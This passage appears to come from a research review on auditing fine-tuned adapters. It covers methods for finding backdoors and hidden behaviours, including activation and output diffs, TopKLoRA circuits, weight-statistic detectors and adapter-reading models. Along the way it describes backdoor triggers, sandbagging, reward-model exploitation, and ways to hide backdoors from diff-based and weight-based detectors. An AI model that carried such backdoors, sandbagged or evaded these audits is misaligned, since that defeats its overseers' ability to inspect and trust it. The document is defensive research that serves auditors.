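| What the agent had | Broad aim correct (grade 2 or more) | Most details correct (grade 4 or more) |
|---|---|---|
| Readings, no questions to the models | 82% | 24% |
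| Readings and 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| No readings, 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

The readings helped far more than extra questions did, but even the best agent usually learned the topic of the training and missed most of the details. For example, an auditor would know that an adapter concerned medicine, but often not what false advice it gave.

Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces come from overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, the model can improve its predictions by representing cakes all the time. To test this, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activations along the average difference with the corresponding part from the original model. Predictions on the training data got worse in all three models tested. Predictions on ordinary text improved in two, as expected if the constant signal is harmful there. In the third, fine-tuning had shifted the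 activations so much that replacing other directions also worsened predictions somewhat.

More varied training should therefore leave weaker traces. Adding one ordinary document for every ten training documents reduced them substantially, and with equal amounts of each, no agent averaged a grade above 2. In some models the mixing also weakened the false facts, so the traces may have faded partly because the models had learned less. Chat training, which uses very varied data, left little or no detectable trace. The 91% figure therefore applies to narrow training, which is easier to recognise than most real fine-tuning.

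These traces may be easier to find in a model's outputs than in its activations. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compares only the outputs of the models before and after fine-tuning. At each position in a sample of ordinary text, it finds the tokens whose scores rose most after fine-tuning, then counts how often each token appears among them. Its lists contained more relevant words than those of Minder and colleagues' method at every tested mixture of training data and ordinary documents, and an agent using its lists also got better grades. On a model with many hidden biases, one pass found words related to about a third of them. Because the original scores of unlikely words are also available, the comparison can detect changes too small to affect what the model writes.

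Kocher and colleagues can also separate the words into groups that tend to rise together. For a model trained on false facts about both cakes and comments in Python code, one group was mostly about baking and another mostly about programming. A third consisted almost entirely of pieces of words in capital letters, because the synthetic training documents had headings in capitals. An auditor could mistake such a group for a sign of something the model had learned to do.

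Descriptions in sentences can be more specific than word lists. Blasi Núñez and colleagues gave activation differences to natural-language autoencoders and recovered the secret word for most of the models that had learned to conceal one. The most informative positions came before the user's prompt, so the fine-tuned model did not need to generate any tokens. On emergent misalignment, the method outperformed questioning the model without access to its activations, but did worse than the best methods for comparing models. The researchers also tested whether subtracting activations makes sense, using analogies such as "king" minus "man" plus "woman". At the position of the word itself, 80 to 87% of the descriptions named the expected answer, and they almost never mentioned the subtracted word.

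All these comparisons work only if the adapter does something on the text the auditor uses. Suppose a rank-1 adapter's reading vector is at right angles to nearly every activation in ordinary text but not to those caused by a trigger. Its one number then stays near zero on ordinary text, and so does the difference between the two models. Petrowitsch and colleagues came close to this by training backdoored models with a penalty for behaving differently from the host on prompts without the trigger. The words that would have identified the backdoor then fell far down the lists for both activation and output differences. Comparing the weights still found these words, but the researchers could hide backdoors from this comparison in other ways, and no single method they tested resisted both kinds of evasion.

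## Does designing a module for inspection make it easier to audit?

Low-rank adapters are designed to reduce the resources needed for training, and their structure doesn't help an auditor. Other small modules have parts that should be easier to read, either by intention or as a side effect of their design. These parts can make it easier to see what a module computes, and sometimes to remove a behaviour cleanly. But the auditor still has to check that the readable parts produce the module's behaviour, and to know which inputs or behaviours to test.

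Carvalho, d'Avila Garcez and Lamb (2022), in *Graph-based Neural Modules to Inspect Attention-based Architectures*, proposed attaching small networks to a language model to turn its activations at chosen points into graphs of concepts that an expert could read and edit. They admit that such a module would itself be a black box, but hope that if it stays small, existing visualisation methods "may suffice to audit" it. Their position paper reports no experiments, so the evidence has to come from other designs.

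### Modules that pass masks to one another

A neural module network answers a question about a picture by running a chain of small networks, each trained for one step. To answer "What colour is the cube to the right of the large metal sphere?", the chain finds the large metal sphere, shifts to the region on its right, finds the cube there and reads off its colour. *Transparency by Design* (Mascharka, Tran and colleagues, 2018) describes such a network in which the steps that locate things pass on only a mask, a grid with one number between 0 and 1 for each region of the picture.

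A module that finds metal objects multiplies the picture's features by the mask it receives, so it ignores any region marked 0. The mask is all that one locating module passes to the next, whereas an attention map doesn't show what information a head copies. The mask's values also don't have to add up to 1, so two metal objects can both get a 1. The "and" and "or" modules need no training. "And" takes the smaller of two masks' values in each region and "or" takes the larger, so an auditor can verify both by reading the code.

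In an earlier network, modules passed on many features at once, and researchers used gradients to visualise what each step attended to. Mascharka and colleagues show that changing a later step from a colour query to a size query altered the picture for an earlier step, so that picture could not have reflected the earlier step alone.

To score their masks, they also generated 1,000 pictures with known object positions and 10,000 questions, then checked whether the centre of each marked region fell on a correct object. Precision is the share of marked regions that are correct, and recall is the share of correct objects that the mask marks. If a picture contains two metal objects and the mask for "metal" marks both plus three patches of background, recall is 1 and precision is 0.4.

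| Version of the network | Precision | Recall | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.41 | 0.86 | 98.7% |
| With a small penalty on every marked region | 0.90 | 0.92 | 98.5% |
| With the penalty and a finer grid | 0.98 | 0.99 | 99.1% |

Most of the original errors were faint marks on the background, which someone looking at a few masks might have dismissed as noise. The penalty more than doubled precision but hardly changed the number of correct answers, so correct answers are poor evidence that the masks mark the right things. *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (2020) points out that if modules do not perform their intended steps, the chain of steps no longer explains the model's behaviour. It proposes comparing each module's output with what a person would expect, and supplying the correct chain so that errors in reading the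 question are not attributed to the modules.

The scores cover only the modules that find objects with a given property, because the modules that read off or compare properties produce no mask. The scores also don't measure whether faint marks affect the answer. A value of 0.05 shrinks a region's features to a twentieth, but a later layer could amplify them again. An auditor could test for this by setting the faint values to zero and checking whether any answers change.

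The scores also depend on the pictures. In another experiment, the training pictures contained cubes in four colours and cylinders in four others. The network identified 90% of shapes in the same colours, but only 22% when the two sets of colours were swapped. A mask for "cube" missed a cyan cube and partly marked a brown cylinder, while the mask for "brown" was correct. The masks made it easy to see that the network had confused shape with colour, but only because the dataset included a second set of pictures designed to expose this mistake.

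### Networks that model their own attention

An attention schema is a simplified model of attention. According to attention schema theory, which the neuroscientist Michael Graziano helped develop, the brain uses one to control what it attends to, much as it uses a model of the body to control movement. A network with an attention schema should in principle be easier to audit, because one part of it represents what the rest is doing.

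Wilterson and Graziano (2021), in *The attention schema theory in a neural network agent*, tested the idea with a simple game. A ball falls through a grid of pixels, and random noise fills the grid except inside a small movable window. The agent has to keep the window on the ball and catch the ball with a paddle. A second grid shows the agent where the window is. When the researchers disabled this second grid after training, the agent did much worse. It is clear what the second grid represents because the researchers wired it to copy the window's position.

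Piefke, Doerig and colleagues (2024), in *Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema*, removed that wiring. Their agent also had a second grid containing a black square, but the agent chose the square's moves and got no reward for matching the window. The researchers trained a separate network to infer the window's position from the second grid alone, to test whether the square had come to track the window anyway. The network was right 61% of the time.

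Even with the square's moves randomised, the network was right 40% of the time, because the square starts where the window starts and both move down one row at each step. This is a better baseline than the 1.6% expected from guessing among the 64 positions, and the agent's control of the square added 21 percentage points to it. The square also provided information beyond that in the noisy picture, raising accuracy from 60% with the picture alone to 81% with both.

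Randomising the square's moves reduced the agent's average tracking reward from 3.74 out of 4 to 0.93, and its catching reward from 1.73 out of 2 to about zero. Someone who only watched the square and the window might have concluded that the square was irrelevant, because it didn't copy the window's movements exactly. An agent whose square was hard-wired to copy the window did no better than the original agent. The square mattered most at intermediate levels of noise. When the noise turned every pixel outside the window black, the window was easy to see without the square. An auditor who tested the square only under those conditions could have concluded that it did very little.

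These tests show that the square carries information about the window and that the agent relies on the square. They don't show whether the agent uses the square as a record of the window. The window nearly always contained the ball, so a square that recorded the ball's path could also have passed both tests. An auditor could distinguish these possibilities by moving the window away from the ball and checking whether the square follows the window or the ball.

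### Attention schemas in transformers

Liu, Bolotta and colleagues (2023), in *Attention Schema in Neural Agents*, applied the idea to the kind of attention used in transformers. A small recurrent network, which keeps a running memory, receives the attention layer's output. It is trained to predict the final attention output by minimising the squared error, and it also produces a mask of zeros and ones that switches off some of the attention scores. This design did slightly better than four alternatives in cooperative games, though Liu and colleagues call the results preliminary.

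Farrell, Ziman and Graziano (2024), in *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*, used a similar design in image classifiers and asked whether it made the classifiers' attention easier for other networks to recognise. They recorded a classifier's attention as it sorted pictures and made a shuffled copy of each record. A second network then learned to tell real records from shuffled ones, a task where guessing would be right half the time.

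| Network whose attention was recorded | Reader with a schema | Reader without a schema |
|---|---|---|
| With a schema | 80.9% | 70.6% |
| Without a schema | 54.6% | 52.8% |

The schema made no significant difference to how well networks sorted pictures, so added complexity is an unlikely explanation. In another experiment, two networks coloured a picture together and lost reward when they chose the same pixels. The average reward was 2.04 for pairs in which both networks had a schema, 1.91 for mixed pairs and 1.76 for pairs without schemas.

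Farrell and colleagues suggest that training a network to predict its own attention makes that attention more regular. But their result could also come from how they recorded attention. For networks with a schema, they saved the scores after the mask had set some of them to zero, whereas the other networks had no mask. Shuffling may be easier to detect when it moves zeros out of their usual places. Testing networks that have the mask but no prediction task would settle this. The result is also weak evidence about human readers, since telling real attention from shuffled attention does not require knowing what the attention does.

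*Attention Schema-based Attention Control (ASAC)* (Saxena, Jurado Ruiz and colleagues, 2025) puts a module inside the attention calculation. The module compresses the attention scores into entries from a fixed codebook, rebuilds the scores from those entries, and adds the result to the original scores before the softmax. The codebook could be useful for visual inspection because it is a finite list, and an auditor could draw the scores its entries produce.

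Saxena and colleagues judged the module mainly by the model's accuracy on various tasks, which is weak evidence of how well the module represents attention. They also compared which entries the model used for different tasks. Usage differed between photographs of everyday objects and photographs of house numbers (p = 0.005), but not significantly between eight tasks on photographs of eyes. They interpret this as the model reusing entries for similar tasks. However, almost any module that responds to its input would respond differently to such different photographs, and the lack of a significant difference between the eye tasks does not show that usage was the same.

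Even an accurate model of attention can change the host's behaviour. If this module reproduced every score perfectly, adding its output to the original scores would double them. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 would become 4, 2 and 0, and the largest attention weight would rise from 0.67 to 0.87.

### Checking a module that predicts attention

The first check is to compare predicted with actual attention on inputs outside the training data. This comparison needs a good baseline, because attention is often easy to predict. If a head always puts 0.95 of its weight on the first token, a module that predicts 1 for that token and 0 for the rest will have a small error on every row, even though it doesn't predict how the remaining 0.05 is distributed. The auditor should compare the module with a simple rule that always predicts the head's average attention map, and separately score the weights outside the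 attention sink (the first token in this example).

The auditor should next test whether the prediction is connected to how the module controls attention. In the main design of Liu and colleagues, the prediction and the mask are separate outputs of the recurrent network, and only the mask acts on the scores, so overwriting the prediction would not change the attention. The auditor should instead intervene on the memory that both outputs share, for instance by inserting the memory from another input, and check whether the actual attention changes to match the new prediction. Setting the whole mask to ones would show how much the module's control matters. In a design where the prediction itself controls attention, the auditor can edit the prediction directly.

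### An adapter with only a few active units

TopKLoRA, which Masiak and colleagues described in full in October 2026, removes most of the freedom to mix an adapter's units without changing its output. It does so by adding two steps between the adapter's matrices. For an input x, it adds

(α/r) · B · TopK_k(ReLU(Ax))

to the output of the host's matrix, where α is a constant and *r* is the number of units. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and TopK keeps the *k* largest values and sets the rest to zero. Suppose there are four units, *k* is 2, and Ax is (3, −1, 0.5, 2). The two steps leave (3, 0, 0, 2), so apart from the constant, the adapter adds three times the first column of B and twice the fourth.

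If we multiply the third unit by 10 and divide its column of B by 10, an ordinary adapter's output stays the same. In this one, the third unit's value becomes 5, which displaces the fourth unit and changes the output. Reversing a unit's sign also changes the output, because ReLU then removes different values. The only changes that preserve the output are renumbering the units or multiplying them all by the same positive number, with B adjusted to match. On a heat map, these would change only the order of the rows and the scale of the colours.

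Each unit's row of A therefore determines when it becomes active, and its column of B determines what effect it has. Both are trained only through the task. This is an advantage over an SAE, whose directions may have little effect on the output.

### Finding and removing a behaviour

Masiak and colleagues tested TopKLoRA with the hateful answer described earlier, on three host models with up to 7 billion parameters. For two of the hosts, they also trained ordinary adapters of the same rank. Their search ranks units by how much they account for the difference between the same prompts with and without the trigger. It then tests larger and larger groups from the top of the ranking on 1,000 prompts until it finds one that is both necessary and sufficient, which they call a circuit. When a unit is switched off during these tests, the next largest does not replace it, and the host's weights stay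 unchanged.

The table gives median results from five training runs. "Skill kept" is the share of the improvement in following ordinary instructions that remains after the researchers switch off the circuit. It can exceed 1 because the scores, which come from another language model, are somewhat noisy.

| Host and layers with adapters | Circuit size, ordinary LoRA | Circuit size, TopKLoRA | Skill kept, ordinary LoRA | Skill kept, TopKLoRA |
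|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, one layer | 89% of units | 22% | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Gemma 2 2B, nine layers | 69% | 7% | 0.28 | 0.98 |
| Gemma 2 2B, all layers | 41% | 3% | 1.02 | 1.03 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, one layer | 97% | 68% | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, nine layers | 91% | 23% | 0.32 | 1.03 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, all layers | 58% | 10% | 1.04 | 1.02 |

TopKLoRA's circuits are around ten times smaller than ordinary LoRA's in the best cases, but only 1.4 times smaller in the worst. The benefit is clearest with adapters on nine layers, where removing the circuit removed the hateful answer and changed little else. Switching off the same number of random TopKLoRA units usually left the hateful answer intact. In ordinary LoRA, switching off as many random units as the circuit contains usually removed the answer, as expected when that group makes up most of the adapter.

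The comparison may exaggerate TopKLoRA's advantage. The units of an ordinary adapter are arbitrary, so the number of them in a circuit is arbitrary too. The experiment measured only the mixing of units that training happened to produce, and a different mixing of the same adapter's units might concentrate the behaviour in fewer of them. Even so, an auditor with a TopKLoRA adapter would not have to look for a better mixing.

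Switching off the circuit also worked on held-out prompts. The hateful phrase appeared on at most 3 of 4,000 for any adapter, a success rate of at least 99.9%. Some of these exceptions may have been harmless responses to the prompt. One prompt asked for a humorous ending to a statement beginning "I hate doing chores", but the researchers had not kept the answers, so this could not be checked.

To check that the search finds the right units, Masiak and colleagues trained further adapters in which they confined the behaviour to a known set of units. Switching off the whole set always removed the behaviour. When the set contained 8 of the 64 units on each matrix, a median of 98% of the circuit lay inside it, compared with 12.5% expected by chance. With only 2 of the 64, the median was 39%, compared with 3% by chance, so the search still did much better than chance but its circuits could include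 many units from outside the set.

Sufficiency tests on the same adapters kept only the known set of units active. The set reproduced the behaviour well enough in just 2 of 11 adapters, although a smaller group from within it did so in all 11. Some units in the set apparently suppress the behaviour when the rest of the adapter is off, so a group can fail the test even though it contains a smaller group that passes.

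Circuits are not unique either. When the search considered units in single-layer adapters in different orders, it kept groups that overlapped by only 7 to 23%, and all the resulting circuits passed both tests.

### When the auditor does not know the behaviour

The main limitation is that the auditor must already know the trigger to build the prompt pairs and the response to run the tests. If the same adapter had a second hidden behaviour with a different trigger, the first circuit could pass every test while the second behaviour remained. The measure of retained skill uses ordinary instructions, so it would probably miss the second behaviour too.

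An auditor with no known behaviour to start from could examine the units one at a time. This is more worthwhile than in an ordinary adapter because the units have fixed identities, but the nine-layer Gemma adapter has 4,032 units and the largest adapter in the study has 19,600. Masiak and colleagues did not study what individual units respond to.

Testing the model's answers would sometimes reveal the behaviour by accident. Masiak and colleagues checked 75 adapters of both kinds, and 16 gave the hateful answer at least once in 1,000 prompts without the trigger. Several of these prompts asked the model to transform or classify a text, such as by decoding a cipher. The other 59 adapters never gave the hateful answer, so an auditor relying on these prompts would have missed the behaviour in most of the adapters.

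Fifteen of the Gemma adapters can be downloaded as interpretable-finetuning's *TopKLoRA sleeper organisms*. They would allow a harder test of the design, in which auditors who haven't been told the trigger or the response have to find out whether an adapter hides anything.

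## Can software read an auxiliary module more reliably than a person?

An auditor who does not know a module's trigger could use software to inspect the module. Software can examine every weight of an adapter and apply the same test to thousands of adapters. Some programs return only a verdict, such as "poisoned". Others are language models that describe an adapter in words or write text that activates it. In the published tests, these programs often detect that an adapter contains something hidden, and some can identify its topic even when ordinary questions to the model reveal nothing. They rarely recover the trigger, and their wrong answers sound as convincing as their right ones.

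### Giving the weights a standard form

Mixing an adapter's units changes A and B but not their product BA, so a program that compared the raw entries could treat two equivalent adapters as different. To avoid this, researchers convert each adapter to a canonical form that is the same for every A and B with the same product.

Singular value decomposition (SVD) provides one. It writes the adapter as

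BA = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σ_r u_r v_rᵀ,

where the v's are directions that the adapter reads, the u's are directions that it writes, and all of them have length 1. The v's are at right angles to one another, and so are the u's. The numbers σ₁, σ₂ and so on are the singular values, from largest to smallest. If an input of length 1 points along v₁, the adapter adds a vector of length σ₁ along u₁. A singular value therefore measures how strongly the adapter responds to one direction. It carries no information about what the direction means or what the host does with the result.

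Suppose an adapter's A is [[3, 0], [0, 1]] and its B is the identity matrix. If we mix its units with the matrix M = [[1, 1], [1, −1]], A becomes [[3, 1], [3, −1]] and B becomes half of M. The two versions look different, but BA is [[3, 0], [0, 1]] in both, so its SVD gives the same singular values, 3 and 1, and the same directions.

For a host matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, BA has almost 17 million entries, so Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, use a shortcut. A QR decomposition writes B as Q_B R_B, where the columns of Q_B have length 1 and are at right angles, and R_B has only *r* rows and columns. Doing the same for Aᵀ gives

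BA = Q_B (R_B R_Aᵀ) Q_Aᵀ.

The two Q matrices don't change any lengths, so the small matrix in brackets has the same non-zero singular values as BA. At rank 16, the small matrix has 256 entries.

The canonical form is not completely unique. Reversing the signs of u₁ and v₁ together leaves the matrix unchanged, and when two singular values are equal, any rotation of their directions is equally valid. The SVD also forces the directions to be at right angles, so if training produced two meaningful directions at 45 degrees, the SVD would mix them. The SVD makes adapters comparable, but its directions may not be the ones a person would want to label.

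Reading these directions as words needs a control. *From LoRA to Language* (2026) applied this method to adapters trained to play ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. For every adapter, most of the game's command words ranked first in at least one list. Each adapter has hundreds of lists, because there are 28 layers, two matrices per layer, several directions per matrix and two signs per direction. Ranking first in one of them therefore did not distinguish one adapter from another.

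The strongest direction in a weight change does not always contain the hidden behaviour. *svd on weight differences for model auditing*, a forum post, describes reducing every weight change to its top singular direction before auditing the model. On models from AuditBench, a collection of 56 models with hidden behaviours, the success rate was 85 to 98% for those that had learned their behaviour from synthetic documents, but only 18 to 38%, close to the baseline, for those trained on example conversations.

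### A verdict from twenty numbers

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues built a detector that never runs the model. It looks at one layer of an adapter and calculates five statistics for each of the four attention matrices (query, key, value and output):

- the largest singular value, σ₁;
- the overall size of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared singular values;
- the share of σ₁ in the sum of all the singular values;
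- the entropy of the singular values, which is low when a few of them dominate;
- the kurtosis of the matrix's entries, which is high when a few entries are extreme.

The idea is that a backdoor is usually a simple rule linking a trigger to a response, so one strong direction can carry most of it. Singular values of 9, 1, 1 and 1 have the same sum as 3, 3, 3 and 3, but σ₁'s share of the sum is 0.75 rather than 0.25, and the entropy is 0.84 rather than 1.39. A logistic regression turns the 20 numbers into a score between 0 and 1.

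The researchers trained a separate detector for each of three host models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, using 400 harmless and 100 poisoned adapters per host. They tested each detector on 50 new harmless adapters and 50 new poisoned ones, and all three classified every adapter correctly.

This is a strong result for a narrow test. Every poisoned adapter used one of two triggers, the rare token "cf" or the phrase "Important update:", and both also occurred in the detector's training set. The harmless test adapters came from four public datasets of instructions, mathematics problems and questions. None had learned a harmless rule of the same form, such as answering in French after a certain tag, so we can't tell whether the detector responds to malice or to simple rules in general. All the main tests used rank-16 adapters on layer 21. In a comparison of layers, a combined measure of the separation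 between poisoned and harmless adapters was 0.79 at layer 21 but 0.07 at layer 9.

The best single statistic also differed between hosts. It was kurtosis for Llama, the share of σ₁ for Qwen, and entropy for Gemma. Anyone screening adapters for a new host therefore needs a labelled collection for that host. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues also assume that the attacker does not know about the detector. An attacker who knew about it could try to spread the change over more directions.

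A perfect score on 50 harmless adapters is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 6%, at 95% confidence. Suppose the true rate is 1%, the detector catches every bad adapter, and 1 in 1,000 adapters in a public repository is bad. Among 1,000 adapters, the detector will flag the bad one and about 10 harmless ones, and the auditor still has to find out which flagged adapter is bad. Cutting 1,000 candidates to about 11 is well worth a few minutes of computing, but a flag alone is not enough evidence to call an adapter malicious.

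A detector's verdict also doesn't show what the adapter does. On Llama, Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues projected the strongest direction of one matrix onto the vocabulary and checked whether the top 20 words included words from the planted response, such as "HACKED". They counted a missing word as rank 21. The average rank was 4.75 when 5% of the training examples were poisoned and 9.59 at 3%, but 20.35 at 1%, almost the same as for harmless adapters. The detector could therefore flag adapters even when this direction didn't reveal the planted response.

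*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) recommends using two tests for this reason. The first is a single statistic based on the sizes of the weight changes, which takes less than a second to compute and can flag an adapter before anyone runs it. The second is a behavioural test that runs the model to identify what the adapter responds to. The behavioural test worked on other hosts without adjustment, but the weight statistic had to be recalibrated for each one. Even knowing the training data may not be enough to identify the trigger. The paper found that, after training on the same poisoned examples, Qwen models responded mainly to the token "RFC" and a small Llama model responded mainly to "per".

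### Making the model describe its own adapter

*Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduces Diff Interpretation Tuning (DIT), which trains a second adapter to make a fine-tuned model describe how it has changed. The auditor attaches both the adapter under investigation and the DIT adapter to the host, then asks a question such as "What topic were you trained on?" The weights under investigation need no special encoding because they act on the host as they normally would.

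To train the DIT adapter, the researchers need many other adapters whose behaviour they already know. They made 4,760 of rank 1, each of which makes the model bring up one topic, such as American basketball, after a certain three-digit code. They used 4,660 of these for training, adjusting only the DIT adapter to make the correct answers more likely, and kept the other 100 for testing.

A language model graded the answers from 1 to 5. On the host Qwen3-4B, DIT scored 4.76, compared with 1.21 for asking the same question without the DIT adapter and 1.38 for guessing the topic from the answers to 20 ordinary questions. DIT also scored above 4.5 when the trigger was an invisible character instead of a code, although its training included no such triggers.

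When Goel and colleagues trained DIT to report the trigger code instead of the topic, it failed on all 100 test adapters for each of five hosts. They suggest that finding a trigger may be harder in principle than finding a topic, much as finding the password that makes a program print something is harder than listing what it can print. DIT also failed on other kinds of training. A version trained on hidden topics scored 1.25 at summarising what an adapter had learned from news stories, compared with 1.00 for simply asking the model.

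*Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to a much wider range of behaviours. It used a host with 70 billion parameters and several kinds of training behaviour, and added a training stage that favours accurate reports over invented ones. One test used nine models that had learned to answer encrypted harmful requests in the same cipher. For seven of them, the five most likely guesses included the correct behaviour in at least one of five runs. The reports described the loss of refusals but never mentioned a cipher. Another model had learned 52 habits that exploit a reward model's biases. Across 100 questions, the adapter revealed 16 of them but never the underlying aim of getting high reward scores.

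The adapter's main weakness is false reports. When a model has none of the behaviours the adapter learned to report, the adapter tends to describe behaviours from its own training set. Shenoy and colleagues found that it reported sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability) in 33.0% of answers for two models that sandbagged and in 15.8% for comparable models that didn't. If one model in 100 sandbags and the same rates apply, a single report of sandbagging raises the probability that a model is sandbagging from 1% to only about 2%.

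Memorisation is one cause of poor performance on new models. In *WaXup*, Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026) trained a DIT-style reader on 520 adapters. After 300 steps, it had seen each one about 18 times and could reproduce the adapters' descriptions almost perfectly, but with further training it became slightly worse on AuditBench. They then created extra training examples by averaging the weights of two adapters and asking for a description that combined both behaviours. This raised the share of answers that named the hidden behaviour from about 15% to 20%, but the gain was less than half a percentage point on the hardest quarter of the models. Averaging two adapters also can't produce a kind of behaviour that neither has.

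### Feeding weights to a language model

*LoRAcles*, a 2026 workshop paper, instead describes giving the adapter's weights to a language model as input, without running the adapter. According to the published description of one version, *LoRAcle*, a program computes the SVD of each weight change and keeps the 16 strongest directions on the side that connects to the residual stream. With seven kinds of matrix in 48 layers, this gives 5,376 vectors. The program adds each vector to the reading model's residual stream at a placeholder token, and the model then answers questions as usual.

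Before adding a vector, the program rescales it to match the length of the vector already there. The reader therefore receives the directions in order of strength, but not their singular values. An adapter running at a tenth of its original strength would give the reader exactly the same input, even if it no longer had any noticeable effect.

DIT needs adapters with behaviours that researchers have designed. *LoRAcles* instead trains adapters on small sets of ordinary documents and uses questions about those documents to train the reader. This is practical to repeat for up to 100,000 adapters. The resulting readers set a new record on AuditBench and were the first tools with more than trivial success at identifying triggers defined by their meaning. But they are prone to hallucination and report only the most salient changes, so they are of limited use for anything but narrow training. The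 bias towards salient changes is the more serious problem for an auditor who wants to show that an adapter does nothing beyond what the reader describes, because a conspicuous harmless behaviour could keep a small harmful one out of the description.

The published reader was tested on 181 adapters it had not seen in training. Its average loss on the tokens of the correct answer was 1.80 when it received the right weights, 2.49 with random vectors and 2.68 with another adapter's weights. The difference of 0.88 between the first and last figures means that each correct token was about 2.4 times as likely, on average, with the right weights as with another adapter's. The reader must therefore be getting information from the weights. Its descriptions usually have the right subject but can attach the wrong name to an event.

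*loracle-ablation-N2500-loras* gives results for smaller training runs, which varied only the number of adapters. AuditBench counts a model as solved if at least one of several answers is correct.

| Adapters used to train the reader | AuditBench models with at least one correct answer | Share of all answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 14.3% | 4.8% |
| 5,000 | 25.0% | 8.3% |
| 10,000 | 23.2% | 8.9% |
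| 25,000 | 30.4% | 9.8% |

These runs fall well short of the full method, but the gap between the columns matters for any reader of this kind, because an auditor who doesn't know the hidden behaviour can't pick out the one correct answer. In the last row, about nine in ten answers would have misled the auditor.

### Reading activations and single directions

An activation oracle is a fine-tuned copy of a language model that answers questions about the original model's activations. As *Activation Oracles* (2025) explains, the question contains placeholder tokens, and the program adds an activation vector v to the oracle's own vector h at each placeholder:

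h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖.

The rescaling gives vectors from different sources a comparable scale, so the oracle also accepts SAE features and differences between activations. An auditor could also give it a column of an adapter's B matrix. The oracle learns from questions with known answers, such as which tokens came before or after the activation, or what was in a system prompt that is not in its input.

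An oracle nearly always gives an answer. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that an oracle's stated confidence does not reflect the uncertainty in the activations. Repeating the question and counting how often the same answer comes back is a better guide. An oracle can also fail on particular concepts. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) points out that a concept can be present in an activation without appearing in the oracle's answer, so an answer that doesn't mention deception, for example, is weak evidence that the activation is unrelated to deception.

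*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) introduced natural-language autoencoders, which need no questions or labels. One model describes an activation in words, and a second model tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that lead to an accurate reconstruction. The second model is the weak point, because wording that helps it rebuild the activation may not be true or meaningful to a person.

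In November 2026, De Schamphelaere and colleagues proposed generating examples instead of descriptions. Their maximally-activating example metamodel, or MAEM, receives a direction v and writes a text x. Its score is the highest cosine similarity between v and the activations h_t(x) that the text produces at any token *t* in the original model:

s(v, x) = max over t of cos(v, h_t(x)).

The model first learns from pairs of directions and matching texts, then trains with reinforcement learning to raise the score directly. The method closely resembles feature visualisation for images, but produces readable prose. On activations from new web text, a single MAEM text reached an average similarity of 0.80 after subtracting what all activations have in common, compared with 0.60 for the best match in a search of 10 million tokens.

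MAEM, the text-writing model, could identify the word triggers of backdoored rank-1 adapters but not the three-digit codes. It was tested on 32 adapters with word triggers and 16 with codes, and had never been trained on adapter directions. Each adapter's response was a short list of related words, such as "rage, hate, destroy". The table gives the share of 16 generated or retrieved texts that named the target.

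| What the texts should name | Source of the texts | Word triggers | Numeric triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response, from the direction the adapter writes | MAEM | 85% | 21% |
| Trigger, from the direction the adapter reads | MAEM | 69% | 0% |
| Trigger, from the direction the adapter reads | Corpus search | 49% | 5% |

MAEM's figures use the better sign of each direction. An auditor who doesn't know the target would have to look at both signs, which lowers the 69% to 35%. That is still plenty, since about a third of the texts would mention Norway. At most 2% of the texts matched a different adapter's target, so lucky guesses don't explain these results.

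On trigger codes, the much simpler corpus search did slightly better than MAEM. MAEM also fails on some SAE features. Of 512 features, 6.5% never became active on any of 64 texts, and MAEM failed far more often on features that respond to lists and tables than on those that respond to topics. Its texts are also less varied than real ones. Descriptions that another model wrote from MAEM's texts matched only 38% of the passages that activate the feature, compared with 71% for descriptions based on real passages. A person looking at MAEM's texts would get too narrow an idea of what a feature responds to.

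### Whose knowledge is in the description?

A language model that describes activations may answer from its own knowledge of the world rather than from the activations. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested Patchscopes and a trained reader called LIT, which works much like an activation oracle.

They began with a benchmark from earlier papers, in which the reader has to give facts such as a country's currency, using activations from a text about the country. With Llama 3.1 8B as both the host and the reader, LIT was right 64% of the time and Patchscopes 38%. The same model also scored 64% when given the original text instead of the activations. A reader could therefore do well on the benchmark by recovering the text from the activations and then answering the question itself.

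For a stricter test, the researchers trained the host on invented people with invented countries, foods and games, so that only the host had been trained on the answers. Both methods scored zero on all six attributes. In another version, they shuffled real attributes among the people, and the readers' answers matched the stereotypes suggested by the names better than the facts the host had learned. Finally, they trained the readers on the facts instead of the host. The readers named favourite foods correctly 38 to 45% of the time, although the host's activations could not have contained the answers.

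These experiments are good evidence against trusting the details of a description without checking them. They used host models of about 8 billion parameters and methods older than natural-language autoencoders, so the newer readers may do better. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) adds that a model may read its own activations better than other models do simply because it already uses the same coordinates, which wouldn't count as introspection. An auditor needs the description to be correct, so whether to call it introspection is mostly a question of terminology.

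The controls with mismatched adapters show that some information comes from the module. The *LoRAcle* reader did much worse when given another adapter's weights, and MAEM's texts almost never named another adapter's target. The most likely explanation is that readers can recognise a familiar topic from the weights and then fill in the details from general knowledge, which would explain why a reader can get an event right but the name wrong. It would also explain why codes are so hard to recover, since general knowledge doesn't help in guessing a code such as 864. But Goel and colleagues suggest that triggers are inherently harder to recover, which explains the difficulty with codes equally well, and Li and colleagues did not test readers of weights.

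An auditor can easily run similar controls. If a reader gives the same description for the suspect adapter, a harmless adapter and a random one of the same size, the description is not evidence about the suspect. Testing the reader on an adapter that contains a known invented fact would show whether it can report anything that could not be guessed.

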